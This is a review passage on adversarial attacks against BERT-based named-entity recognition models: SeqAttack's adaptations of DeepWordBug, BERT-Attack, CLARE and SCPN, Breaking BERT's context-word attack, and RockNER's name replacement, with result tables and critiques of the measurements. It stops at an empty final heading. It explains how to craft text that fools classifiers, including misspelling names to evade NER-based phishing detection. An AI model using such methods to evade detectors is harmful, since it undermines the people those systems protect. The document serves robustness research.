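Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). It ranks the words by importance and misspells the top ones by swapping two letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one, so that "Team" becomes "Taem", "Texm", "Tem" or "Tezam". Gao and colleagues designed it partly for models with a fixed dictionary, which map any misspelt word to the same "unknown" vector. BERT instead splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, though these may retain little of the original word's meaning.

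SeqAttack caps the number of single-character edits at 5 or 30. It has two versions of the attack. DeepWordBug-I can misspell any word, and DeepWordBug-II can misspell any word except the names.

BERT-Attack uses one BERT to attack another. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) feed the sentence to a BERT that has not been fine-tuned and take its most likely predictions at a chosen position as substitutes. They don't mask the original word, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. SeqAttack lets BERT-Attack replace only words tagged O, and no more than 40% of the words in a sentence. It also prevents BERT-Attack from using names, such as "Amsterdam", as substitutes or replacing a number with a word.

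*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces CLARE, which masks a position and uses a language model to fill it. CLARE can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. SeqAttack drops the merging and applies the same bans on changing or adding names. If "recently" were inserted between "Maria" and "Lopez", SeqAttack's tag repair for insertions would label the three words B-PER, O, B-PER, a valid sequence that marks two people instead of one.

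SCPN rewrites the whole sentence. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained it to paraphrase a sentence into a given grammatical structure, such as a question, and picked the twenty most frequent structures in their data (*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, 2018). Crowdworkers judged that 18% of its outputs were not paraphrases and another 19% were ungrammatical. SeqAttack removes immediate repetitions from SCPN's output and keeps a paraphrase only if it contains at least one of the original names. It then gives those names their original tags and tags every other word O.

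That last rule will sometimes give the wrong label. If a paraphrase turned "the Netherlands" into "Holland", the new word would get an O, and a model that tagged it as a location would seem to have invented an entity. The goal function ignores invented entities, which helps here because the labelling mistake does not raise $S$, although it still lowers the model's measured precision.

### What the attacks did to BERT

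Simoncini and Spanakis fine-tuned BERT-base on CoNLL-2003 and attacked 256 test sentences with the strict goal function. Each attack could use at most 512 queries and 120 seconds per sentence. An attack succeeds on a sentence if the model misclassifies at least one entity. The label score is the share of a sentence's entities that the model gets wrong. Both this score and the share of words changed are averaged over only the sentences where the attack succeeded.

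| Attack | May edit names? | Sentences fooled | Label score | Words changed | Precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug-I, 5 edits | yes | 78% | 64% | 24% | 48 / 49 / 49% |
| BERT-Attack | no | 44% | 20% | 22% | 72 / 88 / 79% |
| CLARE | no | 37% | 56% | 70% | 78 / 81 / 79% |
| DeepWordBug-II, 30 edits | no | 30% | 23% | 21% | 82 / 93 / 87% |
| DeepWordBug-II, 5 edits | no | 27% | 24% | 18% | 86 / 92 / 89% |
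| SCPN | if one name survives | 18% | 58% | 66% | 90 / 92 / 91% |
| None | – | – | – | – | 98 / 99 / 98% |

(Simoncini and Spanakis call the first of the three final figures accuracy, but it behaves as precision: F1 is the harmonic mean of it and recall.)

BERT-Attack fooled about 18 more of the 256 sentences than CLARE did, a difference that could be partly chance. The two attacks tie on F1, but CLARE lowered recall more. Multiplying the share of fooled sentences by the label score roughly estimates the share of true entities the model lost overall. The estimate is 9% for BERT-Attack and 21% for CLARE. For every attack in the table, it is within four points of the actual fall in recall.

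BERT-Attack instead did much of its damage by lowering precision. For every 100 true entities, a recall of 88% and a precision of 72% mean 12 missed entities and about 34 wrong predictions. Some of the wrong predictions will be missed names with the wrong type or boundary, but many must mark entities where the original text had none, and these errors don't count toward the attack's success. Some could also be real names that the attack inserted because its filter on substitutes failed to exclude them. Yang, Wu and Zhao (2023), in *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference*, give an example from an ordinary text attack, which replaced the Chinese word for "world" with the one for "WTO".

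The low label score, which averages 20%, also raises the possibility that some of the counted successes were sentences in which the model only invented an entity. If every fooled sentence had lost at least one true entity, that average would mean that these sentences typically contained five or more entities, and few sentences in CoNLL-2003 do.

Both word-level attacks, CLARE and BERT-Attack, had done better against sentence-level classifiers. When Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked a BERT-base model that sorts news articles by topic, CLARE succeeded on 79% of texts while changing only 6% of the words, and BERT-Attack succeeded on 63%. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison with NER, but an NER attack that must keep the names intact cannot use many of the edits these attacks make. In the news task, 64% of CLARE's replacements were of nouns, because topic classifiers rely heavily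 on them. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) likewise found that three attacks on classifiers generally replaced proper nouns and abbreviations.

### Is a misspelt name still the same name?

The largest gap in the results is between the two versions of DeepWordBug. With five edits, it fooled the model on 78% of sentences when it could misspell names and 27% when it could not. Allowing thirty edits outside the names raised the second figure only to 30%, so the location of the edits mattered far more than their number.

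The 78% success rate is accurate only if misspelt names keep their tags. They usually do, since most readers would still take "Olso" for a city. But deleting one letter turns "Iran" into "Ian", and a model that then tags it as a person may be right. Substituting one letter turns "Iran" into "Iraq", which keeps the tag correct but names a different country. Simoncini and Spanakis report no human check of the altered sentences, so nobody knows how many of the successful attacks changed the correct tag, as in the "Ian" example. Five edits can also make a short name unrecognisable.

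How a model should treat a misspelled name depends partly on the application. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a phishing-email detector that uses NER to find who the sender claims to be, and tests its robustness by applying DeepWordBug to those names. A scammer may well misspell a brand on purpose, so this detector should recognise the disguised name. In a system that looks names up in a database, a garbled name may be useless even if it is tagged correctly.

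Later evidence suggests much of the weakness is real. In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues replaced names with others from the same category in Wikidata, a public database, so the attack introduced no misspellings. On OntoNotes, a corpus with 18 entity types, replacing up to three context words per sentence cut F1 from 90.3% to 79.6%, and replacing up to three name words cut it to 51.1%.

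### Retraining on the attacks

Simoncini and Spanakis also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked sentences to the training data. They trained a BERT-base model on 5,000 CoNLL-2003 sentences, about a third of the training set, to simulate a shortage of data. They then attacked the model on those sentences, added some of the successful examples to the training data, retrained from scratch and attacked the new model. This time they used the plain goal function and limited DeepWordBug-I to five edits and 45 seconds per sentence.

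| Added examples | F1, clean test set | F1 under attack | Sentences fooled | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 51% | 89% | 78% |
| 500 | 90% | 72% | 84% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 77% | 82% | 70% |
| 1,500 | 90% | 77% | 84% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 79% | 82% | 67% |

With 500 added examples, F1 under attack rose by 21 points, while the share of fooled sentences fell by only 5. This could not happen with a sentence-level classifier, because each text has one label and accuracy under attack rises exactly as much as the share of fooled texts falls. When Li, Zhang and colleagues retrained their news classifier on CLARE's examples, the attack rate fell by 18 points, which measures the whole improvement. A tagger, however, can improve without getting any more sentences entirely right. If an attack makes it miss all three names in a sentence before retraining but only one afterwards, the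 sentence counts as fooled both times, even though recall has risen from zero to two thirds.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because the label score should have reflected such an improvement, but it fell by only 7 points. Multiplying the label score by the share of fooled sentences, as before, gives an estimate that the model missed 69% of entities before retraining and 60% after. Recall under attack was 50% before and 71% after, so the model actually missed 50% and 29%. The estimate was close for every attack in the first experiment, but here it is too high by 19 and 31 points.

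The most likely cause is the plain goal function, which counts a flip from B to I as a success. Simoncini and Spanakis scored with the seqeval library, which by default treats a stray I tag as the start of an entity, so a one-word name with such a flip still counts as found. If so, many of the attack's remaining successes against the retrained model did not make it miss any entities, and the 84% understates how much retraining helped.

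Retraining against BERT-Attack also worked, though there was less room for improvement. Adding 500 examples cut the share of fooled sentences from 20% to 16% and raised F1 under attack from 89% to 94%. With 1,000 examples, the share fell to 12%. Clean F1 rose by a point, which fits Simoncini and Spanakis's suggestion that fluent word-level examples could also serve as extra training data. They advise against using DeepWordBug's output this way, because real text is unlikely to contain such garbled sentences.

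They tested each retrained model only against the attack it had trained on, so it is unknown whether training on misspelt names helps a tagger when someone changes the context words, or the reverse. Morris and colleagues ran such a test on a sentence-level model, a small recurrent sentiment classifier. Training against TextFooler's synonyms raised its accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23% to 40%, so some protection carried over, but its accuracy on unaltered text dropped from 77% to 62%.

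### Time limits and easy sentences

The time limit probably had a large effect on the results. BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of sentences in the first experiment but only 20% in the second, even though the second used a more lenient goal function and a model trained on less data, which should both have made the attack easier. The obvious disadvantage was that it had 60 seconds per sentence instead of 120. A limit in seconds also makes a model look more robust on slower hardware, a problem that a limit on queries avoids.

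The cap of 512 queries seems to have limited CLARE as well. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues found that CLARE, run in SeqAttack, usually generates more than 1,000 candidates for a sentence. For one sentence about Japan's football team, it tried one word after another between "Japan" and "began", including "ai", "ama" and "ans", and none of the ten attempts they print worked. Where CLARE succeeded, it needed about 33 queries on average. Its 37% may therefore depend as much on the order in which it tried its candidates as on BERT.

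Differences like these make attack rates hard to compare across papers, as do differences in constraints, a problem also noted in TextAttack's documentation. For a similar reason, *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which describes an attack on sentence-level classifiers, leaves out comparisons with methods that use much larger query budgets. Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues report that their attack fooled the model on 54% of CoNLL-2003 sentences, ten points more than BERT-Attack at the same share of changed words. But their attack could replace names, which BERT-Attack cannot do in SeqAttack, and it used the model's gradients to choose the words.

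Simoncini and Spanakis also limited the 256 sentences to those in which the model got at most 10% of the entities wrong, which means no errors in any sentence with fewer than ten entities. This is a sensible way to separate the attack's effect from the model's ordinary errors, and it explains the clean F1 of 98%. But it excludes sentences the model already labelled poorly, so the F1 scores under attack are probably higher than they would be on the full test set.

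All the results come from BERT-base on a single collection of English news, CoNLL-2003. This dataset partly explains SCPN's low rate because, as Simoncini and Spanakis point out, SCPN's twenty sentence templates fit it poorly. Many of its entries are headlines or sports results, which have no ordinary sentence structure to rearrange. In a paper mainly about attacking span boundaries, Yang and colleagues also tested their own adaptation of CLARE against RoBERTa-large on four other test sets in English and Chinese. It succeeded 41% to 56% of the time, but they counted any change in the predicted tags as a success, even if the model only tagged an entity that wasn't there.

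## Changing the words around a name: Breaking BERT

SeqAttack searches for edits that disrupt the model's labels for all the names in a sentence together. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) attacks one name at a time. Its main experiment changes only the context words, so a successful attack makes the model mislabel a name whose spelling has not changed.

### One attack per name

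The method adapts TextFooler. It runs a separate attack for each name in a sentence, starting from the original text each time, because the model may rely on different words for different names.

The attack first ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, but leaves out all names. Let $z_j(t, X)$ be the model's raw score for tag $t$ at the $j$-th token of the target name in sentence $X$. Write $y_j$ for the correct tag and $\hat{y}_j$ for the tag the model predicts once word $w$ is gone. The importance of $w$ is a sum over the name's tokens:

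$$I_w = \sum_j \Big[ z_j(y_j, X) - z_j(y_j, X_{\setminus w}) + d_j \big( z_j(\hat{y}_j, X_{\setminus w}) - z_j(\hat{y}_j, X) \big) \Big]$$

Here $d_j$ is 1 if the deletion makes the model mislabel token $j$ and 0 otherwise. A change from an I tag to the B tag of the same type doesn't count as a mistake. Suppose a name has three tokens, and deleting "bought" makes the model label one of them O. If the correct tag's score for that token falls by 4 and O's score rises by 2, the token contributes 6. If the other two tokens keep their tags but the scores of those tags fall by 0.5 and 0.2, the importance of "bought" is 6.7. Because the attack deletes only context words, the model still outputs scores for every token of the name.

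It then works down the ranking, collecting substitutes and filtering them by part of speech and similarity much as TextFooler does. A substitute needs a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the word vectors, which for "bought" admits "obtained" but not "forfeited". The altered sentence needs a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. The choice among the remaining candidates is different, because a name can have several tags:

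1. If any candidate makes the model mislabel the whole name, take the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
2. Otherwise, take the candidate that breaks the most tags, or if none breaks any, the one that lowers the correct tags' scores most. If no candidate lowers them, keep the original word. Move on to the next word, counting only the tags that are still right.

The search ends when the model mislabels the whole name or no words remain. Unlike SeqAttack, it does not limit the number of queries or the share of words changed.

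### When part of a name survives

Dirkson and colleagues illustrate a half-finished attack with one substitution:

| | The | Republic | of | China | bought / purchased | flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "bought" | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | I-LOC | O | O |
| With "purchased" | O | O | O | B-LOC | O | O |

The model now misses "Republic" and "of". The label for "China" has changed from I-LOC to B-LOC, which counts as correct in this attack. Two of the three words are wrong, so this is a partial success, which requires at least half of the name to be mislabelled but not all of it. The attack would have been a full success if "China" had also been labelled O or B-ORG, and a failure if the model had mislabelled only "Republic".

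Entity-level F1 ranks these outcomes differently. The partial success above lowers the score more than losing all three tags does, because it produces a spurious name, "China", as well as a missed one. It may also matter more to a user, since the Republic of China is Taiwan's official name and the remaining tag refers to a different government.

### How often BERT lost the name

Dirkson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base three times on each of four datasets, with a different random seed each time. They attacked 500 test sentences per dataset (487 for NCBI-disease), each with at least one name and one verb. The verb requirement excludes many of the bare sports results in CoNLL-2003. Success rates cover only names that the model had labelled correctly before the attack.

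| Dataset | Text and entity types | Names in sample | Full success | Partial success | Context words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | news, 4 types | 1,343 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 15.6% |
| W-NUT 2017 | online discussions, 6 types | 787 | 42.2% | 51.6% | 13.2% |
| BC5CDR | biomedical, diseases and chemicals | 1,221 | 38.8% | 45.9% | 12.3% |
| NCBI-disease | biomedical, diseases | 897 | 20.2% | 29.3% | 12.4% |

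The full success rates varied by less than a point across seeds and are not directly comparable with SeqAttack's. Each name had its own altered copy of the sentence, so BERT did not lose 36.3% of its CoNLL names on any single version of the test set.

Dirkson and colleagues add the full and partial success rates together and report that the attack caused labelling errors in 87.3% of names in CoNLL and 93.8% in W-NUT. These totals look too high. A one-word name cannot be partly mislabelled, so if the 51.0% partial rate for CoNLL excluded full successes, more than half of the correctly labelled names would need to have several words. In the full CoNLL test set, fewer than half do. The partial rate may in fact include the full successes, which would explain why it exceeds the full rate by 7 to 15 points for every model and dataset in the study. If so, the attack caused errors in about 51% of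 CoNLL names in all, and the full success rate is the safer figure to use.

NCBI-disease looks the most robust, partly because it has only one entity type, so the model can miss a disease but can't label it as another type. In 53% of the full successes on CoNLL, the model gave the name the wrong type. If only names that the model missed altogether count as successes, the rates are 17% for CoNLL, 20% for NCBI-disease, 26% for W-NUT and 35% for BC5CDR.

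By contrast, Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, found W-NUT less affected than the other datasets. They changed five context words per sentence, which generally cut BERT's F1 by 10 to 20 points, and they argue that short, noisy posts keep a model from relying heavily on context. Much of the disagreement could come from how the effect is measured. A model that finds 50% of the names and loses 42% of those under attack drops 21 points of recall. One that finds 90% and loses 36% of those drops 32 points, even though the attack succeeds less often.

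### One word, usually close by

Changing a single word was enough in over 75% of the cases where the attack fooled BERT. If that share holds for full successes, one substitution was enough to make BERT lose at least 27% of the CoNLL names. The remaining attacks must have changed many more words. In a sentence with 20 context words, one substitution changes 5% of the context. If three quarters of attacks changed 5%, the other quarter would have to change nearly half of the context for the average to reach 15.6%.

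The harmful changes were concentrated within two words of the name, on either side, and often replaced verbs. More distant words mattered mainly in lists. In one sentence that counts nuns and priests by nationality, BERT seems to have used other items in the list to label the target. Longer sentences and sentences with more replaceable words were easier to attack, partly because the search had more places to try.

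Without the importance ranking, full success on CoNLL fell from 37.3% to 9.5%. The first figure is a point higher than the main result, and Dirkson and colleagues don't explain why. The drop is surprisingly large because the procedure is supposed to continue until it runs out of words, so the ranking should change only the order in which it tries them. They also don't describe how the unranked version chose its words, so it may have tried fewer of them. Chen and colleagues found random selection to be among their more damaging methods, though it somewhat reduced similarity to the original sentence. They changed a set number of words and did not test candidates against the victim model.

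### BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT

For the two biomedical datasets, Dirkson and colleagues also attacked two models pre-trained on scientific text. BioBERT is BERT trained further on biomedical papers, with the same vocabulary of word pieces. SciBERT (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) has the same architecture as BERT but was trained from scratch on 1.14 million papers, 82% of them biomedical. Its new vocabulary shares only 42% of its pieces with BERT's.

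The clean F1 scores below come from Beltagy and colleagues, who took BioBERT's from its own paper.

| Model | NCBI-disease: clean F1 | NCBI-disease: full success | BC5CDR: clean F1 | BC5CDR: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.9 | 20.2% | 86.7 | 38.8% |
| BioBERT | 89.4 | 20.9% | 88.9 | 37.9% |
| SciBERT | 88.6 | 26.4% | 90.0 | 45.0% |

SciBERT beats BERT on clean text in both datasets but loses about six more names in every hundred under attack, a difference far larger than the variation between seeds. BioBERT beats BERT by a similar amount on clean text and is about as robust.

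Some of SciBERT's disadvantage could come from which names are counted in the success rate. A better model labels more names correctly before the attack, and the extra ones may be the hard ones. But even if the attack succeeded on every additional name that SciBERT found, this would explain only about two of the six points.

Dirkson and colleagues suspect that SciBERT's vocabulary is to blame. Its tokenizer has fewer pieces for general English, so it may split an everyday substitute for a scientific word into fragments. But SciBERT also wasn't trained on the books and Wikipedia text originally used to train BERT, so it may have learned less about such words. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Beltagy and colleagues released a SciBERT with BERT's vocabulary, but they trained it starting from BERT's weights, so it differs from the standard SciBERT in both respects. Attacking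 that version would show whether training on scientific text is itself harmful, which BioBERT's result already makes unlikely. Isolating the vocabulary's effect would require a model trained from scratch on the same papers with BERT's vocabulary.

The comparison does support the idea that biomedical pre-training need not make a model less robust if the model keeps what it learned from general text. *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) also supports this. BioBERT's scores fell least in its adversarial tests, a result the paper attributes to a larger and more varied training corpus.

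### Replacing the name, and how the sentences read

In a second attack, Dirkson and colleagues left the context unchanged and replaced the name with another of the same type from the same dataset. They drew 50 candidates at random, removed any that changed the sentence too much as measured by the encoder, and counted the attack as successful if any of the rest caused a labeling error. The attack succeeded for 97.5% of names in CoNLL, 89.5% in W-NUT and over 99% in the biomedical datasets, where BioBERT and SciBERT did no better than BERT.

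*Breaking BERT* concludes that BERT cannot recognise names from context alone. That conclusion is too strong, because the attack tries up to 50 replacements for a name and counts as a success if any one of them fools the model. If each replacement fools the model with probability $q$, independently, then at least one of 50 does so with probability $1-(1-q)^{50}$. This reaches 97.5% when $q$ is about 7%, so BERT could have labelled about 93% of the replacements correctly. The real figure is unknown, since some names are harder than others and the filter left fewer than 50 candidates in some cases. Except on CoNLL, the replacements that worked were significantly rarer in the training data than the names they replaced, so unfamiliar names seem to be part of the problem.

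Four doctoral students with a background in linguistics rated the grammar of 100 original sentences and 100 from each attack, for CoNLL and BC5CDR, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two students rated each dataset.

| | CoNLL, rater 1 | CoNLL, rater 2 | BC5CDR, rater 3 | BC5CDR, rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.51 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.78 |
| Context attack | 3.05 | 3.68 | 3.86 | 4.35 |
| Name replaced | 3.30 | 4.37 | 3.85 | 4.67 |

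The context attack lowered every rater's average score significantly, but by less than a point. The raters agreed only weakly with each other, especially on biomedical text. Typical faults were "one dossiers" and "openness" in place of "open". In one case the attack replaced the verb "vie", as in vying for a post at the UN, with "existence", because the word vectors conflated it with the French word for life. The raters judged only grammar, so the study did not have people check whether the altered sentences kept their meaning or labels.

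### Do the substitutions change the meaning?

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) concluded that 96% to 99% of successful word-substitution attacks on sentence-level classifiers do not preserve meaning. It studied TextFooler, BERT-Attack and two similar methods. The figure is an estimate because crowdworkers rated single substitutions rather than whole attacks. They saw 100 substitutions per method, each with a few words of context, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the meaning survived. A substitution was valid if its average rating reached 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack was valid only if all its substitutions were.

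If a share $v$ of substitutions is valid and a share $\pi_i$ of attacks changes $i$ words, the share of valid attacks is roughly

$$\sum_i \pi_i v^i.$$

For TextFooler, $v$ was 0.24, so an attack that changes one word would be valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 6%, and one that changes three 1%. Averaged over the attacks TextFooler made, the estimated share of valid attacks was about 4%.

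*Breaking BERT* takes its substitutes from the same kind of word vectors, but usually changes just one word. If its substitutions were as good as TextFooler's, about 18% of its successful attacks would preserve the meaning. The objection would still apply to about 82% of them, instead of 96%.

Its two filters probably don't help much. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that of an attacked word's 30 nearest neighbours in vectors of this kind, on average only 0.22 were synonyms in the sense the sentence needed and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. They also found that a sentence encoder's similarity score stayed at roughly 0.8 or above when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, so a threshold of 0.8 excludes very little. Morris and colleagues used human judgment to set thresholds of 0.90 for words and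 0.98 for sentences. The median successful attack in *Breaking BERT* had a sentence similarity between 0.92 and 0.95, so most would fall below the sentence threshold. Hauser and colleagues consider those thresholds too strict, because they also exclude substitutions that people accept.

### Does the name keep its label?

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) describes attacks on sentiment classifiers that flip the real sentiment of the text, so the original label is no longer correct. An unedited name can keep its correct label even when the words around it change. Dirkson and colleagues report that the substitutes for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" include "paddled". "Maria Lopez paddled the Internet" is nonsense, but "Maria Lopez" still refers to a person.

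People can often label a name without any context. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, took 200 CoNLL words that a context-only model had mislabelled. Annotators who saw only the word labelled 66% of them correctly, compared with 23.5% for annotators who saw the sentence with the word hidden. Choosing words that the context-only model got wrong favours the word over its context, but the result still shows that people could label many words correctly even if a verb in the sentence were badly chosen.

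The exceptions are names that could belong to more than one type. Chen and colleagues give the example of "Wilson", which is a company when the next word is "rackets" but a person when it is "guidance". A model is right to change its label when one of these words replaces the other. CoNLL has many such names because its city names often refer to sports teams, which count as organisations. The verb beside the name may be the only clue to whether it means the city or the team, and the attack most often changed verbs beside names.

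The objection is therefore most serious where the model gave a name the wrong type, as in about half of the full successes on CoNLL. It is weaker where the model missed a name altogether, since "Oslo" is a name of some kind in almost any sentence. Film titles and products in W-NUT are an exception, because many consist of ordinary words. The objection is weakest for the biomedical data, where 86% to 100% of the full successes were missed names. A drug such as clonazepam is a chemical whatever verb is next to it, so SciBERT's extra losses are probably real errors.

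Even so, a real error on a strange sentence may be weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary text. Dirkson and colleagues noticed that BERT often failed when a rare word replaced a common one, such as "salubrious" for "healthy". Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler also tends to replace common words with rare ones. On a news-topic task, the words it removed had appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and the words it inserted 18 times. Training with important words replaced by randomly chosen neighbours, without running any attack, cut TextFooler's success rate on that task from 85% to 52%. Dirkson and colleagues suggest training taggers on rarer context words too, but did not try it.

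## Replacing the names themselves: OntoRock and the Name Regularity Bias test

In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) gave nearly every name in a test set a single replacement and scored all their models on the same altered text, whereas Dirkson and colleagues tried up to 50 replacements for each name. RockNER is the method, and OntoRock is the test set made with it from OntoNotes. OntoRock covers eleven types of name, including people, organisations, geopolitical entities (countries, states and cities) and other locations, such as mountain ranges and lakes.

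### One sentence through RockNER

One of the sentences is "Next is Yang Yang, a host of Beijing Traffic Radio Station", which contains a person and an organisation. RockNER works as follows:

1. A linking program matches "Beijing Traffic Radio Station" to its entry in Wikidata.
2. A query finds the entry's class. Wikidata lists Beijing itself as a "big city", and the class here would be something like "radio station". Lin and colleagues checked the classes by hand and removed wrong links.
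3. Other members of the class become candidates, but only if the NER systems under test mislabel them when the name stands alone as a whole sentence.
4. A random candidate replaces the original, in this case "Beijing Tiyu Guangbo". RockNER treats people differently, combining first, middle and last names from Wikidata at random, so "Yang Yang" becomes "A.A. Sidhu".
5. RockNER then masks up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, and BERT fills the gaps from left to right. RockNER skips BERT's best guesses and uses words ranked between 100th and 200th. For "host", it would pass over an obvious choice like "presenter" for something less expected that still fits the grammar. It makes several versions and selects those that lower the score of BLSTM-CRF, the weakest model in the study.

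With only the names replaced, RoBERTa-CRF labelled the radio station as a person. Lin and colleagues consider "a host of" an explicit clue. The phrase rules out a person, but a programme can also have a host, and OntoNotes labels programmes as works of art.

### Six systems, and what they got wrong

BLSTM-CRF is a recurrent network trained only on OntoNotes. The toolkits spaCy and Stanza were also trained on other labelled data, and the other three systems build on pre-trained language models. The table gives entity-level F1.

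| System | Original test set | New names | New context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

The systems rank in the same order in every column. New names lower each system's score by 29 to 44 points, and new context lowers it by 5 to 7. For every system, making both changes lowers the score by about the sum of the two separate drops.

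Lin and colleagues also broke down RoBERTa-CRF's errors:

| What the model did with a name | Replaced names | Unchanged names |
|---|---|---|
| Right type and boundaries | 63% | 86% |
| Right type, wrong boundaries | 9% | 2% |
| Wrong type | 17% | 5% |
| Missed it | 11% | 7% |

The paper describes the last column as results on the original test set, but the model's recall there was 91.8%, not 86%. The percentages fit the 494 names in OntoRock that RockNER left unchanged. Either way, wrong entity types account for the largest part of the increase in errors. Confusion between locations and geopolitical entities grew most, by 30 points, though the test set has only 179 locations.

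Some of the boundary errors come from the length or wording of a name and have little to do with whether it is unfamiliar. RockNER replaced "New Year" with "Restoration Day of the Independent Czech State", which has many more tokens for a model to mislabel. RoBERTa-CRF tagged only the first three words of "Jim Henson Company Lot", and tagged them as an organisation, although the full name is labelled as a facility.

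The errors caused by new names and by new context hardly overlapped. Only 4% of the names that the model got wrong in either test were wrong in both. Lin and colleagues infer that the two attacks target different weaknesses, but the overlap is low partly because new names caused far more errors, lowering RoBERTa-CRF's recall by 28 points, compared with 5 for new context. If the comparison covers only these added errors, the overlap could be at most 17%, and it would be about 4% if the errors were independent. If the comparison also includes the model's ordinary errors, chance would give about 11%, so the two attacks did tend to affect different names.

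### Do the models memorise names?

*RockNER* concludes that NER models tend to memorise names instead of reasoning from context, because new names did much more damage than new context. But it replaced 93% of the names and only about one word in ten of the text, so a model that relied heavily on context would still have had most of that context.

The share of distinct words in geopolitical names that had appeared in the training data fell from 75.92% in the original test set to 17.30% in OntoRock. For all entity types together, it fell from 68% to 31%. A model can do badly on unseen names without having memorised the old ones. For instance, it may have learned typical place-name spellings, which the new names don't follow.

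In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) replaced names without first checking which ones models would fail on. They gave the people, places and organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set Indian or Vietnamese names, replacing banks with banks and newspapers with newspapers. BERT's F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. A recurrent network with fixed word vectors fell from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6. These scores aren't directly comparable with OntoRock's, because they count single tokens, which is more lenient than entity-level F1, and the news articles are different. Still, BERT lost 3 to 6 points here and 31 on OntoRock, so much of the OntoRock loss probably comes from how RockNER selected its names.

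That selection also provides evidence against pure memorisation. RockNER kept names that the tested systems mislabelled in isolation, yet RoBERTa-CRF labelled 63% of the replacement names correctly in sentences, so the surrounding words must have helped. The randomly assembled person names may not have gone through the filter, but even if the model labelled all of them correctly, it also labelled at least 48% of the other replacement names correctly. However, a name alone is an unusual input sentence, so a model might mislabel a name there that it would otherwise know.

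Names seem to be a stronger clue than context. In *Interpretability Analysis*, Agarwal and colleagues trained one BERT on single words and another on sentences with the target word hidden. On CoNLL, the word-only model reached a token-level F1 of 80.3, the context-only model 51.6, and ordinary BERT 92.5. Relying on the name is often sensible, since many sentences would still make sense with a person, a team or a city in the same position.

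Lin and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa-CRF less dependent on particular names by adding altered sentences to its training data. The best method replaced the letters of each name with random ones but kept the capitals, which raised F1 from 63.4 to 66.3 on new names and from 58.5 to 60.0 on the full test. Swapping names of the same type between training sentences raised the two scores to 64.7 and 59.1. Joining the first half of one sentence to the second half of another lowered them to 61.1 and 56.5, possibly because many of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical. All three methods slightly reduced F1 when only the context changed. The random-letter method uses names that are impossible to memorise, so its small gain suggests that breaking the link between names and types in training isn't enough by itself.

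### Test items chosen because models failed

OntoRock, like AdvGLUE, biases comparisons by choosing test items that particular models get wrong. A new model has an advantage over the original six, because the filter didn't remove names that only the new model could recognise. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that when models' failures decide which items stay in a test, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the answers used for filtering. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty for voting was 4.07 points with eight voting models and 0.39 with 96. The proof doesn't strictly apply to OntoRock, whose filter used answers to isolated names rather than to the sentences it scores, but Li found that about a third of the penalty remained when the models answered in a different prompt format.

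RockNER selected context words that lowered BLSTM-CRF's score, so the choice of words affects the original six models unequally. BLSTM-CRF lost 7.3 points to new context, while the others lost 4.6 to 5.5, and the selection alone could explain the difference. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models on inference and multiple-choice questions. They removed the questions that one model found easy, then ranked all the models on the rest. Nearly every model dropped several places when they filtered with its own pre-trained version. BLSTM-CRF was already last on the original test set, so its rank could not fall, but the measure of how far it trails the other models is unreliable.

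Filtering by failure also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 2% of candidate names have the wrong type in the dictionary, and the models recognise 80% of the others. A filter that keeps only apparent failures discards that 80% but keeps the mislabelled names, whose share rises to

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.2} \approx 9\%.$$

Phang and colleagues saw something similar in real data, where filtering with stronger models left more examples that human annotators had disagreed on. Lin and colleagues checked the classes and links in their dictionary but report no human check of the finished sentences.

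### When the context should overrule the name

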